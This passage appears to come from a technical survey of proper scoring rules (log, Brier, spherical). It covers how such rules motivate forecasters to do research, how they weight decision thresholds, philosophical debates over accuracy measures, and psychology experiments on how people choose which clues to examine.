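with the integral running from 0 to 1. Only the integral depends on the scoring rule. It is the *incentivization index* for squared error, and a lower index is better. If the principal cares about the error raised to some other power ℓ, the integrand becomes (x(1 − x)/G''(x)) to the power ℓ/4.

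For any two rules that meet some mild smoothness conditions, the one with the lower index leaves the smaller expected error whenever the cost per flip is low enough. Neyman points out that no such ranking had to exist. One rule could have done better at a cost of 0.1 per flip, worse at 0.01 and better again at 0.001.

For squared error, the index is 0.0732 for log, 0.0802 for Brier and 0.0889 for spherical, and the lowest possible value is 0.0718. At a cost of 0.0002 per flip, the typical error is 0.038 under log, 0.040 under Brier and 0.042 under spherical. Because squared error falls only with the square root of the stakes, removing even these small differences would take a sizable increase in stakes. To match the log score's precision, a principal would have to raise them by about 20% under Brier and 47% under spherical.

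The ranking of the rules changes if large errors matter more. When the penalty is the error raised to a power, doubling the error multiplies the penalty by 4 at power 2, by 16 at power 4 and by 65,536 at power 16. The table gives each rule's efficiency, which is the typical error under the best possible rule divided by the typical error under that rule.

| Power of the error | hs | Log | Brier | Spherical |
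|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.905 | 0.853 |
| 2 | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.946 | 0.899 |
| 4 | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.979 | 0.940 |
| 16 | 0.962 | 0.982 | 0.999 | 0.984 |
| 128 | 0.927 | 0.951 | 0.984 | 0.995 |

The hs score is −√((1 − x)/x), where x is the probability given to what happened. It penalises confident mistakes even more harshly than log does. Ben-David and Blais used it in a proof about randomised algorithms. Log is almost exactly optimal at power 4, Brier at power 16 and spherical at power 128.

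The pattern follows from where each rule leaves its errors. Under the log rule, the expert estimates rare events very precisely and makes the largest errors near one half. A principal who especially wants to avoid large errors would rather the expert moved flips from rare events to coins near one half. As the power to which errors are raised grows without limit, the best rule makes the spread of errors the same at every frequency x. Its curvature is proportional to x(1 − x), so it is greatest at even odds and zero at certainty.

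Few principals would measure error by its 16th or 128th power. Neyman considers squared error the most consistent choice, because forecasters minimise it in expectation by reporting their own credence, which is also what a proper rule elicits. Under squared error, the log rule is within 1% of the best rule and the spherical rule within about 10%. However, the index weights all frequencies equally. A principal whose questions mostly concern rare events would need different weights, an extension that *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* leaves open.

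### One study, take it or leave it

Some research is all or nothing, as when a student marking a classmate's essay either reads it or doesn't. Li and colleagues analyse an agent that can either do one study at a fixed cost or report its prior, where every payment must lie between 0 and 1. They look for the rule that maximises E[G(posterior)] − G(prior), because this is the highest cost at which the agent will still do the study.

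The best expected-score curve is a V with its point at the prior. Take any convex curve and replace it with straight lines joining its points at the prior and at both ends. A convex curve lies below its chords, so this raises G or leaves it unchanged at every possible posterior, and G(prior) stays the same. The study's value therefore rises or stays the same. The new curve also respects the payment limit, because it is no steeper at the ends than the old one. All of the V's curvature is at the prior, the one credence the agent is sure to hold when it decides whether to do the study.

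In the committee chair example, the prior is 0.7 and the study moves it to 0.9 or 0.5. Under the best rule, the agent in effect chooses between two bets. One gives a score of 3/7 (about 0.43) if the bill becomes law, and the other gives 1 if it doesn't. At a credence of 0.7, both bets have an expected score of 0.3. After the study, the agent either bets on the bill at 0.9 and expects 0.386, or bets against it at 0.5 and expects 0.5. The average is 0.443, so the study is worth 0.143. Under the Brier score, which also ranges from 0 to 1, the study is worth 0.04.

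One drawback of the rule is that every report above 0.7 earns the same score. Li and colleagues note that mixing in a tiny amount of a strictly proper rule makes honesty strictly best again, with almost no loss of incentive to do the research. The principal also needs to know the prior, though not what the study might find. If the principal's estimate of the prior is off by ε, the incentive weakens by at most 3ε.

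Compared with the V-shaped rule, Brier does worst when studies are weak. A study worth v under the V-shaped rule can be worth as little as v² under Brier. On an even-odds question, a source that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.3 under the V and 0.09 under Brier. A source that is right 55% of the time is worth 0.05 under the V and 0.0025 under Brier. But a principal who doesn't know the prior can't do much better with any fixed rule. Li and colleagues prove that, under every such rule, the study's worth in the worst case is at most 32v².

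Peer grading prompted this work. Students mark each other's assignments, and the instructor scores their marks against those of the course staff. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) reports that the quadratic rule failed in practice to motivate students enough to make an effort. Li and colleagues give no classroom figures, but their theory explains the failure. Suppose 80% of submissions satisfy some criterion, such as stating the base case of a proof by induction. A student who reads nothing can report 0.8 every time and expect a Brier score of 0.84. Suppose reading would raise the student's credence to 0.9 two times in three and lower it to 0.6 otherwise. The expected score then rises only to 0.86. The best V-shaped rule gives 1 point for a correct bet that the submission fails the criterion and 0.25 for a correct bet that it passes.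 Under that rule, reading raises the expected score from 0.2 to 0.283, a gain about four times as large as under the Brier score.

If a rubric has many criteria, averaging their separate scores weakens the incentive further. Suppose there are ten criteria, all at even odds, and reading the submission has a 10% chance of settling each one, independently of the others. With a V-shaped rule for each criterion, reading raises the average score by 0.05. If the student can instead choose, after reading, which single criterion counts, reading raises the score by 0.33, because the student has a 65% chance of settling at least one. Li and colleagues prove that the shortfall from averaging can grow in proportion to the number of criteria, while letting the best criterion count always provides at least an eighth of the achievable incentive.

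V-shaped rules would also change how an agent divides its time among questions. Suppose each question has its own V, with the point at that question's prior p and payments from 0 to 1. A source that is right with probability a, whichever answer is true, is worth (2a − 1) × min(p, 1 − p). Any such source is worth a fifth as much on a 10% question as on an even-odds one. Under Brier, a conclusive answer is worth 0.36 times as much on the 10% question, but a weak clue is worth only 0.13 times as much. The V-shaped rules therefore make weak evidence on the 10% question relatively more attractive than Brier does, and conclusive evidence relatively less attractive.

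### When the principal doesn't know what the agent might learn

A V works badly if research continues after the first finding. Suppose the V has its point at 0.5 and the first finding moves an agent's probability from 0.5 to 0.8. A small further study then can't raise the agent's expected score, because no result of that study could bring the probability below 0.5.

Chen and Yu (2021), in *Optimal Scoring Rule Design*, suppose that the principal knows only a set of studies the agent might face. They look for the rule that makes the least rewarding study in the set as rewarding as possible. Their limit applies to the expected score, so G must stay between 0 and 1 but individual payments need not. This allows the log score, which has no lower limit. If the set contains a single study, the best curve is again a V. If it contains finitely many, each with finitely many findings, a curve made of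 straight segments is optimal, and a linear program can find it.

Curved rules become optimal when the agent can keep refining its forecast in ever smaller steps. If the principal knows only that the variance of the posterior exceeds some minimum, the curvature formula implies that the worst case is a study at the credence where the curve bends least. A curve that bends equally everywhere protects best against this case. That curve is a parabola, so the quadratic (Brier) score is optimal.

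The answer changes if the principal knows that the agent is flipping a coin. After n flips, the next flip moves a credence of q by an amount whose variance is q(1 − q)/(n + 3)², which is small near certainty. The flip is equally valuable at every credence only if G's curvature is proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)), as it is under the log score. If log and Brier are both scaled so that G runs from 0 at even odds to 1 at certainty, the next flip is worth about 0.72 under log at every credence, in units of 1/(n + 3)². Under Brier it is worth 1 at even odds, 0.36 at a credence of 0.1 and 0.04 at 0.01. Brier gives the stronger incentive near even odds but almost none near certainty, so it fails Chen and Yu's worst-case test. For questions with more than two answers, they prove that log beats Brier and spherical in the analogous problem, though they don't rule out every other rule.

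| Source | What the agent can do | Limit on the score | Principal's aim | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | One study or none | Every payment between 0 and 1 | Largest gain from the study | V at the prior |
| Chen and Yu | Small studies of unknown kind | Expected score between 0 and 1 | Largest gain in the worst case | Brier |
| Chen and Yu | Flip a coin repeatedly | Expected score between 0 and 1 | Largest gain in the worst case | Log |
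| Neyman | Flip a coin repeatedly | Perfect forecaster averages 1 | Smallest average error | Near hs at power 2, log at 4, Brier at 16 |

A limit on every payment rules out log. If only the expected score is limited, the principal can threaten a very large penalty in an unlikely event, but this works only if the agent can bear it. If the agent conducts a single study, the principal can put all the curvature at the prior, but an agent that decides after every finding whether to continue needs an incentive at every credence it might reach. The two coin models differ mainly in what the principal wants, but log is optimal in Chen and Yu's and within 1% of optimal for squared error in Neyman's. The case for log is therefore fairly strong for research that consists of repeated sampling, provided the principal can impose the penalties log requires.

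### Many tasks, one budget

Hartline and colleagues consider a principal who wants an agent to work on several questions and has a total budget of 1 to pay for the work. Each question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start. Working on a question costs the agent c and reveals the answer with probability p. Otherwise the agent learns nothing. The cost, the probability and the value the principal places on the agent's effort can all differ between questions.

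If the principal could watch the agent work, it would choose the most valuable set of questions whose total cost is at most 1 and pay only for completed work. This is the *knapsack problem* from computer science, with questions as the items and 1 as the capacity. But the principal sees only the answers, and an agent can guess those without doing any research.

Under the cheapest rule for a single question, the agent receives 2c/p for a right answer, c/p for "don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. If it does no work, it expects c/p whether it says "don't know" or guesses. If it does the work, it expects p × 2c/p + (1 − p) × c/p = c/p + c, and the extra c covers the cost of the work. The principal must therefore be able to pay 2c/p. If this exceeds 1, no rule will get the agent to work on that question.

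Setting aside 2c/p for every question uses up the budget quickly. Suppose each of 100 questions costs 0.003 to investigate and has a 20% chance of revealing its answer. The total cost is only 0.3, but each question needs a reserve of 0.03, so a budget of 1 covers only 33 of them. Most of the reserve is wasted because the agent will almost never find all the answers. Hartline and colleagues instead add up the separate scores, shift the total, and cut it off at 0 and at the budget.

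In this example, the agent could start at 0.5, gain 0.016 for each right answer and lose 0.016 for each wrong one, with its final score kept between 0 and 1. An agent that works on all 100 questions expects to find 20 answers and score about 0.82. Each question adds 0.2 × 0.016 = 0.0032 to its expected score, slightly more than the cost of 0.003. The cap removes the reward for further answers only if the agent finds more than 31, which has about a 0.3% chance. The same budget now supports work on all 100 questions instead of 33.

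This works when there are many questions that each need a small payment, because luck averages out, but it fails when each needs a large one. Suppose there are several questions, and investigating each one costs 0.04 and has a 10% chance of revealing the answer. Each question needs 0.8 of the budget, so separate scores can support only one. For such cases, Hartline and colleagues use an all-or-nothing score, which pays 1 if the agent gives at least a threshold number of right answers and no wrong ones. With a threshold of one, an agent that has found nothing will guess and expect 0.5, and finding an answer raises its expected score to 1.

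The agent will work on three of the questions under that score. The third matters only if the first two reveal nothing, which has an 81% chance of happening. It would then add 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the expected score, so its value beforehand is 0.0405, just enough to justify the work. A fourth question would be worth only 0.036, so the agent would skip it. The same score would suit the 100 questions that take little work badly. The agent would probably have an answer after a handful of them, so it would plan to work on only 16.

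The principal should also choose questions differently under the two scores. With the capped sum, it should favour questions whose value is high relative to their cost. With the threshold score, it should favour those whose value is high relative to their probability of yielding an answer, because each question that is likely to yield one weakens the agent's reason to work on the rest.

This effect is easier to see with an agent that works through the questions one at a time. Under a threshold of one, it stops as soon as it finds an answer, so in the example it has an 81% chance of continuing to the third question. Under the capped sum, it would stop early only if it reached the cap, which is rare.

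Finding the best scheme is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm exists. Hartline and colleagues prove that the better of a capped sum and a threshold score achieves at least 1/1091 of the best value, or 1/561 when the agent works sequentially and doesn't stop while another question is clearly worth its cost. These guarantees hold for any number of questions, but they are too loose to help anyone choose a scheme. The principal must also know every cost and probability in advance.

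Earlier sections used a sum of separate scores with no cap, so the agent could judge unrelated questions one by one. With a cap or threshold on the total, it can no longer do this, because an answer to one question can lower the value of researching another, even an unrelated one.

### When the agent dislikes risk

All these results assume that the agent maximises its expected score. If the agent is risk-averse about the score, for example because it is paid in money, honesty can stop being its best choice even under a proper rule. In Liu and Saona's example, an analyst is paid 100 times a Brier score. If the analyst's credence that a project will succeed is 0.75, an honest report pays 93.75 if it succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an expected payment of 81.25. A report of 0.5 pays 75 either way. A sufficiently risk-averse analyst will prefer the certain 75.

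In Liu and Saona's model, the agent values an uncertain payment z as highly as the certain amount −(1/θ) ln E[e^(−θz)], where a higher θ means greater risk aversion. This analyst starts to prefer the sure 75 to honest reporting at a θ of about 0.023. Someone with that θ would accept a certain 26 in place of an even chance of 100 or nothing. The analyst's best report would then be about 0.63, between 0.5 and the honest 0.75. This fits an earlier finding by Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller, whom Liu and Saona cite, that risk-averse agents move their reports towards even odds.

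Risk aversion also changes how much the analyst will pay for information. The table applies Liu and Saona's formula to three studies under the same payment rule, assuming the analyst always chooses the best report.

| Study | Highest acceptable cost, risk-neutral | Highest acceptable cost, θ = 0.023 |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.5 to 0.75 or 0.25 | 6.25 | 3.2 |
| From 0.5 to certainty | 25 | 25 |
| From 0.9 to certainty | 9 | 14.7 |

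At even odds, an analyst who reports 0.5 scores 75 whatever happens. Acting on a partial clue means giving up that certain score for a risky one, so risk aversion cuts the clue's value by about half. A conclusive answer guarantees a score of 100, so its value doesn't change. At a credence of 0.9, the analyst already faces the risk that the unlikely outcome occurs, and a conclusive answer removes it. Under this rule, risk aversion therefore shifts effort from weak clues to conclusive studies, rather than weakening the incentive to learn across the board. It also raises the value of settling a 90% question from 36% to 59% of the value of settling an even-odds one.

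A principal who knows θ can correct for it. Liu and Saona show that a rule is proper for such an agent when the transformed payments, e^(−θ × payment), satisfy a condition like the usual one for proper rules. For a single yes/no study with payments between 0 and 1, the best rule again has its point at the prior, and its payments depend only on the prior and θ.

A principal that doesn't know θ has fewer options. Apart from rules that ignore the report, the only rules that are proper at every θ pay a fixed higher amount if the answer reported as likelier turns out to be true, and a fixed lower amount otherwise. (Some other payments are possible when the agent reports complete certainty.) With payments of 100 and 0, the first study in the table is worth 25 to a risk-neutral analyst and 22.9 to one with θ = 0.023. But such a rule reveals only which answer the agent thinks likelier, and it gives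 the agent no reason to research a question it is already 90% sure about unless some finding could push its credence below one half.

Liu and Saona also cite work by Nicolas Lambert showing that a principal can elicit exact probabilities by randomising over fixed prizes. If the agent's average score sets its chance of winning a fixed prize, an agent that maximises expected utility wants the highest possible chance of winning, however much it dislikes risk. It should therefore report honestly and rank its studies as a risk-neutral agent would.

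## Which rule matches the decisions the answers serve

An agent can do a lot of research without learning anything its principal needs. If people will act on the answers, one way to judge the log, Brier and spherical rules is by whether they assign high value to studies that would improve those actions. A theorem about proper scores allows this comparison by breaking each score down into the results of many yes/no decisions.

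### A score as a sum over decisions

Suppose a factory owner can spend $2,000 on a precaution that would prevent an accident costing $100,000. The precaution is worth buying if the probability of an accident is above 2%, so 2% is the owner's *decision threshold*. Buying the precaution when no accident would have happened wastes $2,000, and not buying it when one would have happened costs $98,000 more than buying it. The threshold equals the first loss divided by the sum of the two.

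Dividing both losses by their sum gives 0.02 and 0.98. For any threshold t, the scaled losses are t for acting when the answer is no, 1 − t for not acting when it is yes, and 0 for a correct decision.

Now imagine using a single forecast for a decision at every threshold from 0 to 1. Multiply the loss at each threshold by G''(t), the curvature of the rule's expected-score curve there, and add up the results. The total is exactly the gap between the rule's maximum score and the score the forecast earns:

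maximum score − score = ∫ G''(t) × (loss at threshold t) dt

Suppose the forecast is 0.7 and the answer is yes. Only people whose threshold t is above 0.7 make a mistake, and each of them loses 1 − t. The Brier curvature is 2 everywhere, and the integral of 2(1 − t) from 0.7 to 1 is 0.09, so the Brier score is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91.

*Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) traces this representation to work by Shuford and colleagues in 1966, which Schervish generalised in 1989. Conversely, any non-negative weights produce a proper rule, which is strictly proper if the weights are positive at almost every threshold. Each loss depends only on which side of t the forecast falls, so *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) can estimate a classifier's score from queries that reveal nothing else about its probabilities.

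A threshold of 0.02, the owner's threshold, gets about 12.8 times as much weight as a threshold of one half under log, the same weight under Brier, and 0.38 times as much under spherical. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) describes the Brier score as an equally weighted average over all thresholds, and the log score as spreading its weight evenly over the log-odds of the threshold. Log therefore gives thresholds between 0.1% and 1% about as much weight as those between 50% and 91%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) points out that the log score's total weight is infinite.

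A study's value under the scoring rule is likewise the sum of its values at each threshold t, weighted by G''(t). The study helps a person with threshold t only if t lies between the lowest and highest credences it could produce, because otherwise that person would do the same thing whatever the result.

### Research that changes no decision

Suppose the owner's agent puts the risk of an accident at 1% and has time for one of two studies. The first is the safety check from an earlier example, which is equally likely to lower the agent's credence to zero or raise it to 2%. The second has a 10% chance of raising the credence to 5% and will otherwise lower it to about 0.6%.

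| | Safety check | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Value under log | 0.0070 | 0.0052 |
| Value under Brier | 0.00010 | 0.00018 |
| Value under spherical | 0.00005 | 0.00009 |
| Average saving for the owner | $0 | $300 |

The safety check can't raise the agent's credence above 2%. Even after a bad result, the precaution would cost exactly as much as the expected loss it prevents, so the owner gains nothing from the check. The second study has a 10% chance of leading the owner to spend $2,000 to avoid an expected loss of $5,000, so it is worth $300. An agent rewarded by the log score would still choose the safety check.

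Log puts far more weight on a 2% threshold than the other rules do, but it puts even more on lower thresholds, where the check is useful. An owner who could buy the precaution for $1,000 would have a threshold of 1% and would save $500 on average by running the check, compared with $400 from the second study.

No strictly proper rule gives the check zero value. To match the first owner's interests exactly, a score would need all its weight at the owner's threshold of 2%. This would make it a V-shaped rule like those in the previous section, but with its point at 2%. The strongest incentive for a single study comes from a V with its point at the agent's prior, here 1%. With payments between 0 and 1, that rule makes the check worth 0.0051 to the agent and the second study 0.0040. Moving the point to 2% changes these values to 0 and 0.0031. The agent's incentive is weaker, but it now chooses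 the useful study.

A principal who also wants exact probabilities can use a rule that emphasizes some thresholds but gives weight to all of them. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a family of rules with weights proportional to t^(α−1)(1 − t)^(β−1). Setting both parameters to 1 gives the Brier weights, and setting both to 0 gives the log weights. With α = 2 and β = 50, the weight peaks at 2% but stays positive at every threshold between 0 and 1, so honest reporting still gives the strictly best expected score.

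### Decisions that haven't come up yet

Often nobody knows which decisions a forecast will serve. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility*, argues that an agent should then weight each threshold by the probability of facing a decision with that threshold, multiplied by the expected stakes (the sum of the two possible losses). If the agent treats every threshold as possible, the resulting rule is strictly proper. On this account, the agent should use a strictly proper rule because it is uncertain about future decisions, and should choose which one based on the kinds of decision it expects.

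Suppose someone will offer the agent a bet that pays $2 if the answer is yes, at a price drawn at random between $0 and $2. Every threshold is equally likely and the stakes are always the same, so Brier is the right rule. Log suits an agent whose thresholds are also evenly spread but whose stakes are higher near 0 and 1. Under log's weights, the smaller of the two possible losses is always between 1 and 2 units, while the larger grows without limit as the threshold approaches 0 or 1. Someone who buys similarly priced precautions against harms of very different sizes is in roughly this position.

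None of the three rules fits everyday decisions perfectly. Levinstein would buy much more fire insurance at a 1% risk than at 0.01%, which fits the log rule. But the difference between one in a million and one in ten million would not affect any decision, although the log rule's weight keeps rising as the probability approaches zero. For rain, Levinstein considers the spherical rule a good approximation, because decisions about umbrellas and picnics tend to depend on whether rain is more likely than not. But the spherical weight never falls below 35% of its value at one half, and Levinstein doubts that any decision about rain would depend on a threshold of 5%.

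The choice of rule can also determine which study to run. In Levinstein's example, Alice gives her team an even chance of winning tonight. She can find out who is pitching, which will move her credence to 0.75 or 0.25, or take a 20% chance of learning the result and otherwise learn nothing. Finding out the pitcher is better under Brier (0.063 against 0.050) and spherical (0.083 against 0.059), but the chance of learning the result is better under log (0.139 against 0.131). Knowing the pitcher is more useful if her threshold is between about 31% and 69%, but has no value if it is below 25% or above 75%. A chance of learning the result has some value at every threshold, and log gives the extreme thresholds enough weight to rank that study higher.

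The wording of a question also needs to match the decision. Levinstein notes that someone who would carry an umbrella in either rain or snow is betting on "rain or snow". Suppose she gives each a 30% chance, is sure they won't both happen, and takes an umbrella if the combined chance is above 40%. A report on which form any precipitation would take would move one credence to 60% and the other to zero. This would improve her expected scores on "Will it rain?" and "Will it snow?", but the combined chance would still be 60%, so she would take the umbrella with or without the report.

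Machine learning practitioners seldom choose a scoring rule based on the decisions they expect predictions to inform. According to *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, they generally use squared error and log loss mainly because both are differentiable, which makes training easier.

Douven and Marjieh (2026), in the *International Journal of Approximate Reasoning*, tested which rule best predicts correct yes/no judgments. They analysed a large dataset of probability judgments, treating a probability above a given threshold as a belief. Spherical was the best predictor at lower thresholds, and Power 3, from a separate family of power rules, was the best at higher ones. Brier and log were rarely best.

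If the lower thresholds are those near one half, the spherical rule's result is what we would expect from its weights. The log rule's poor performance at high thresholds is more surprising, but it may occur because a few confident mistakes can dominate a log score. The study concerns how well scores track correct judgments, so it bears only indirectly on which questions are worth researching.

### Accuracy apart from decisions

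Levinstein assumes that all value is ultimately practical. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard, in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, object that some truths have no practical use. Their example is the number of blades of grass in the eight largest parks in Belarus at a particular moment, divided by the number of hairs on a particular orangutan's left arm. If an agent is certain that nothing will ever depend on the answer, the weight is zero at every threshold. All reports then score the same, so Levinstein's argument for strict propriety fails.

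Levinstein can reply that even a remote possibility of a relevant decision is enough, and that agents are rarely certain there is none. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard respond with the case of someone who has jumped from a plane without a parachute and could learn, seconds before dying, whether Muir Woods has an even number of giant sequoias. They also argue that false beliefs can be useful, as when a very sick patient takes comfort in expecting to survive. Levinstein excludes cases like the patient's by assuming that agents place no direct value on their own beliefs.

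For an agent that does research to inform someone else's decisions, giving the orangutan question zero weight seems right. The objection has more force if credences have value in themselves, as they do on Oddie's account. Pettigrew notes that a person can add this value to the credences' practical value after deciding how much of one to trade for the other. A factory owner who cares only about the precaution would still skip the safety check, but a scientist who studies industrial accidents might pay for it.

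### The weight of a question

The distribution of weight over thresholds is the *shape* of a scoring rule. It doesn't determine how much one question matters compared with another. For that, Pettigrew uses a weighted Brier score, in which each question has its own positive weight λ and the weights sum to 1:

score = 1 − Σ λ × (credence − truth value)²

In Pettigrew's example, one study would greatly improve the accuracy of someone's credences about the number of blades of grass on a neighbour's lawn, and another would slightly improve their credences about the fundamental nature of reality. The person may still prefer the second study because its subject is more important. Squared error is the squared difference between a credence and the truth value, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. If the first study would reduce the squared error on its question by 0.2 and the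 second by 0.01, the second is the better choice when its question has more than 20 times the weight of the first.

Such weights keep the rule strictly proper because they only rescale the score on each question. This holds only if the weight doesn't depend on the outcome. Suppose a principal triples the Brier penalty whenever a disaster happens, to stress how much disasters matter. An agent with a credence of 10% would then get its best expected score by reporting 25%.

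Weighting a question can't fully correct for a badly shaped rule, because the right weight depends on the kind of study available as well as on the question. By the earlier figures, switching from Brier to log raises the relative value of a conclusive answer to a 1% question about as much as doubling the question's weight would. For a weak clue, the switch raises the relative value about as much as multiplying the weight by 25 would.

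Strict propriety doesn't determine how much weight each question gets. Lewis and Fallis, in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism*, describe a strictly proper rule that gives a weight of 1 to whether squirrels eat nuts and one millionth to everything else, and they deny that it measures accuracy. Pettigrew lets the weights express what a person considers important. For Levinstein, they depend on the decisions an agent expects to face, and she is more likely to bet on rain than on whether the Sahara contains an odd number of grains of sand. Schwarz, in *Decreasing accuracy through learning*, suggests that a general theory may seem to deserve extra weight because it implies many particular truths. If there are 100 ravens, "all ravens are black" is equivalent to 100 separate claims. When an agent works for a principal, the principal has to set the weights, and the agent needs to know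 them before it chooses its studies.

### Ruling out a wrong answer

Some philosophers object to the Brier score on grounds that have nothing to do with decisions. In Pettigrew's weather example, someone with credences of 0.1 in sun, 0.4 in wind and 0.5 in rain learns on a sunny day that it isn't raining. Her Brier score gets worse, but her log and spherical scores improve:

| Rule | Before | After |
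|---|---|---|
| Brier, averaged over the three answers | 0.593 | 0.573 |
| Log | −2.303 | −1.609 |
| Spherical | 0.154 | 0.243 |

Schwarz also discusses these credences in an example adapted from Fallis and Lewis. Lewis and Fallis argue that credences always become more accurate when evidence eliminates a false answer and leaves the others in the same proportions. They call this principle *Elimination* and conclude that the Brier score, which violates it, doesn't measure accuracy.

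Their argument is more striking when there are many wrong answers. Suppose a detective has eleven suspects and gives the real culprit a third of the credence she gives each of the ten innocent ones. Evidence then clears the innocent suspects one by one. Her Brier score, summed over the suspects, falls from −0.03 to −0.125 by the time one innocent suspect remains, then jumps to 1 when that one is cleared too. Her log and spherical scores rise at every step. Lewis and Fallis point out that scientists make much of their progress by eliminating hypotheses, but usually don't eliminate every false one.

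The common reply is that the evidence still had positive expected value. In the weather example, finding out whether it is raining raises the Brier score by 0.14 if it is raining and by 0.18 if it is windy, and lowers it by 0.02 if it is sunny. With the credences above, the expected gain is 0.14. Lewis and Fallis accept the calculation but consider it irrelevant, because they think an expected improvement is a reason to gather evidence only if the score measures accuracy.

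Other philosophers dispute the principle. Dunn, in *Accuracy, Verisimilitude, and Scoring Rules*, argues that it ignores how close each false answer is to the truth, and Park, in *Evidence and the Epistemic Betterness*, calls Lewis and Fallis's conclusions somewhat hasty. Dunn also objects that eliminating one false answer can concentrate credence on another, as in the weather example, where wind ends up with 0.8. Lewis and Fallis grant that this can make credences less accurate, but they think we should compare ratios. The credences in sun and wind both doubled, so they consider the evidence neutral between the two and ruling out rain a clear gain.

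Levinstein's approach supports the Brier score here. Suppose the same person cancels a boat trip whenever she thinks wind is more than 50% likely. At a probability of 0.4, she would go ahead. True evidence raises her probability to 0.8, so she cancels, which is a mistake because it is sunny. The evidence made her decision worse, and the Brier score includes losses of this kind.

The case against Brier also depends on the format of the question. Lewis and Fallis show that log and spherical can violate Elimination too if applied to each answer as a separate yes/no question. In the weather example, the average spherical score then falls from 0.550 to 0.495.

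This dispute matters to a principal who pays for research by how much the score improves, but not to an agent that chooses studies by their expected score. Under Brier, an agent that correctly ruled out rain on this sunny day would lose money. Such losses should be uncommon, because they occur only when the correct answer is one the agent considered relatively unlikely.

### Discovering truths and creating them

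In *Interventions in inquiry*, Carr (2025) questions whether good inquiry is simply whatever leads to accurate credences. In Carr's example, a biologist finds an isolated ecosystem whose future is very hard to predict. If she burned it to ash, her beliefs about it would become more accurate than observation could make them. If accuracy were the only aim of inquiry, she would be required to burn the ecosystem, and Carr takes this to show that accuracy is not the only aim.

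In another of Carr's examples, a researcher wants to predict where a group of birds will be next January. The researcher could follow sightings and webcams, or build a sanctuary with so much food that the birds will certainly be there. The second method gives the more accurate forecast, so a scoring rule would favour it if the costs were equal. Carr objects that inquiry aims to discover truths, not to create them.

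Importance weights don't solve the problem. Carr supposes that there are many similar ecosystems, so even if watching this one could reveal general scientific laws, which deserve extra weight, the others would probably reveal the same laws.

Carr explores, without endorsing, the alternative view that accuracy counts only for matters the inquirer can't influence. Suppose an inquirer could dye all the balls in an urn blue before someone draws one. On this view, learning that the drawn ball is blue has no value for her inquiry, but learning that it would have been blue without the dye has value.

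The formula for the value of a study assumes that research reveals an answer without changing it. Levinstein similarly sets aside decisions in which an act affects the event in question. A principal who wants to know where the birds would go naturally must therefore forbid the sanctuary separately, or score the agent only on questions whose answers it can't affect.

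## Laboratory studies of which questions people ask

An agent that can calculate the value of every study will choose the ones its scoring rule values most, but people may not. Psychologists have studied how people choose information since about 1960, usually by giving them a simpler choice than which of ten forecasting questions to research. In the standard design, a participant must guess which of two categories an item belongs to and may first look at one of two clues. The participant has already learned how common each category is and how often each clue occurs in it. The experimenters choose these probabilities so that rival theories of the value of information rank the clues differently.

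### Which score each measure matches

Most of these theories measure uncertainty with a type of entropy and value a clue by the expected reduction in that entropy. Each entropy corresponds to a scoring rule because, up to a constant factor, it equals the rule's maximum score minus the score an honest agent expects. Shannon entropy corresponds to the log score and quadratic entropy to the Brier score. Arimoto entropy of order 2, which equals 2(1 − √Σp²), corresponds to the spherical score.

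A fourth measure, error entropy, is 1 minus the probability of the most likely answer. Psychologists call its expected reduction *probability gain*, which equals the improvement in the chance of guessing correctly. The corresponding scoring rule gives 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. This rule is the 0-1 loss from earlier, stated as a gain, and is proper but not strictly proper.

An experiment by Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues (2010), in *Experience matters*, shows how these measures can conflict. Participants classified drawings of plankton, 70% of which were species A and the rest species B. In one condition, 24% of species B and none of species A had a certain eye colour, while 57% of species A and none of species B had a certain claw colour. (The experimenters varied which body part played which role.) Looking at the eye has a 7% chance of proving that the specimen is B,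 and otherwise raises the credence in A to 75%. Looking at the claw has a 40% chance of proving that it is A, and otherwise lowers the credence in A to just over 50%.

| Measure | Matching score | Value of the eye | Value of the claw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | Log | 0.093 | 0.194 |
| Quadratic entropy | Brier | 0.038 | 0.060 |
| Arimoto entropy, order 2 | Spherical | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| Error entropy | Correct guesses only | 0.072 | 0 |

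All three strictly proper rules favour looking at the claw, because it often makes the answer certain. But a participant who looks at the claw will guess A whatever colour it is, and so will be right 70% of the time, the same as without looking. Looking at the eye raises that figure to 77%.

### Probabilities learned by experience

Nelson and colleagues had participants learn these probabilities from experience. Each participant first classified hundreds of specimens with both features visible, and saw a smiling or frowning face after each guess. Training continued until the participant almost always gave the best available answer, which took the median learner between 690 and 1,082 trials, depending on the condition. Of 129 students, 113 reached this level. The program then hid both features, and on each of 101 further trials the participant could uncover only one before guessing.

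Each of the four conditions had 28 or 29 learners. A computer search had set the probabilities in each condition to make the predictions of two theories differ as much as possible. The theories included information gain, probability gain, *impact* (the expected total change in credences), and a rule of thumb that maximises the chance of reaching certainty.

| Condition | Theories favouring the other feature | Chose higher probability gain, after experience | Chose it when given words and figures |
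|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information gain, impact, certainty | 82% | 27% |
| 2 | Information gain, impact, certainty | 82% | 30% |
| 3 | Impact | 96% | 65% |
| 4 | Certainty | 97% | 58% |

After gaining experience, a large majority in every condition preferred the feature with the higher probability gain. The median participant uncovered that feature on 100 of the 101 trials. Information gain didn't seem to break ties. In a follow-up condition where two features offered the same probability gain, only 12 of 22 participants preferred the one that was more informative under all three strictly proper rules.

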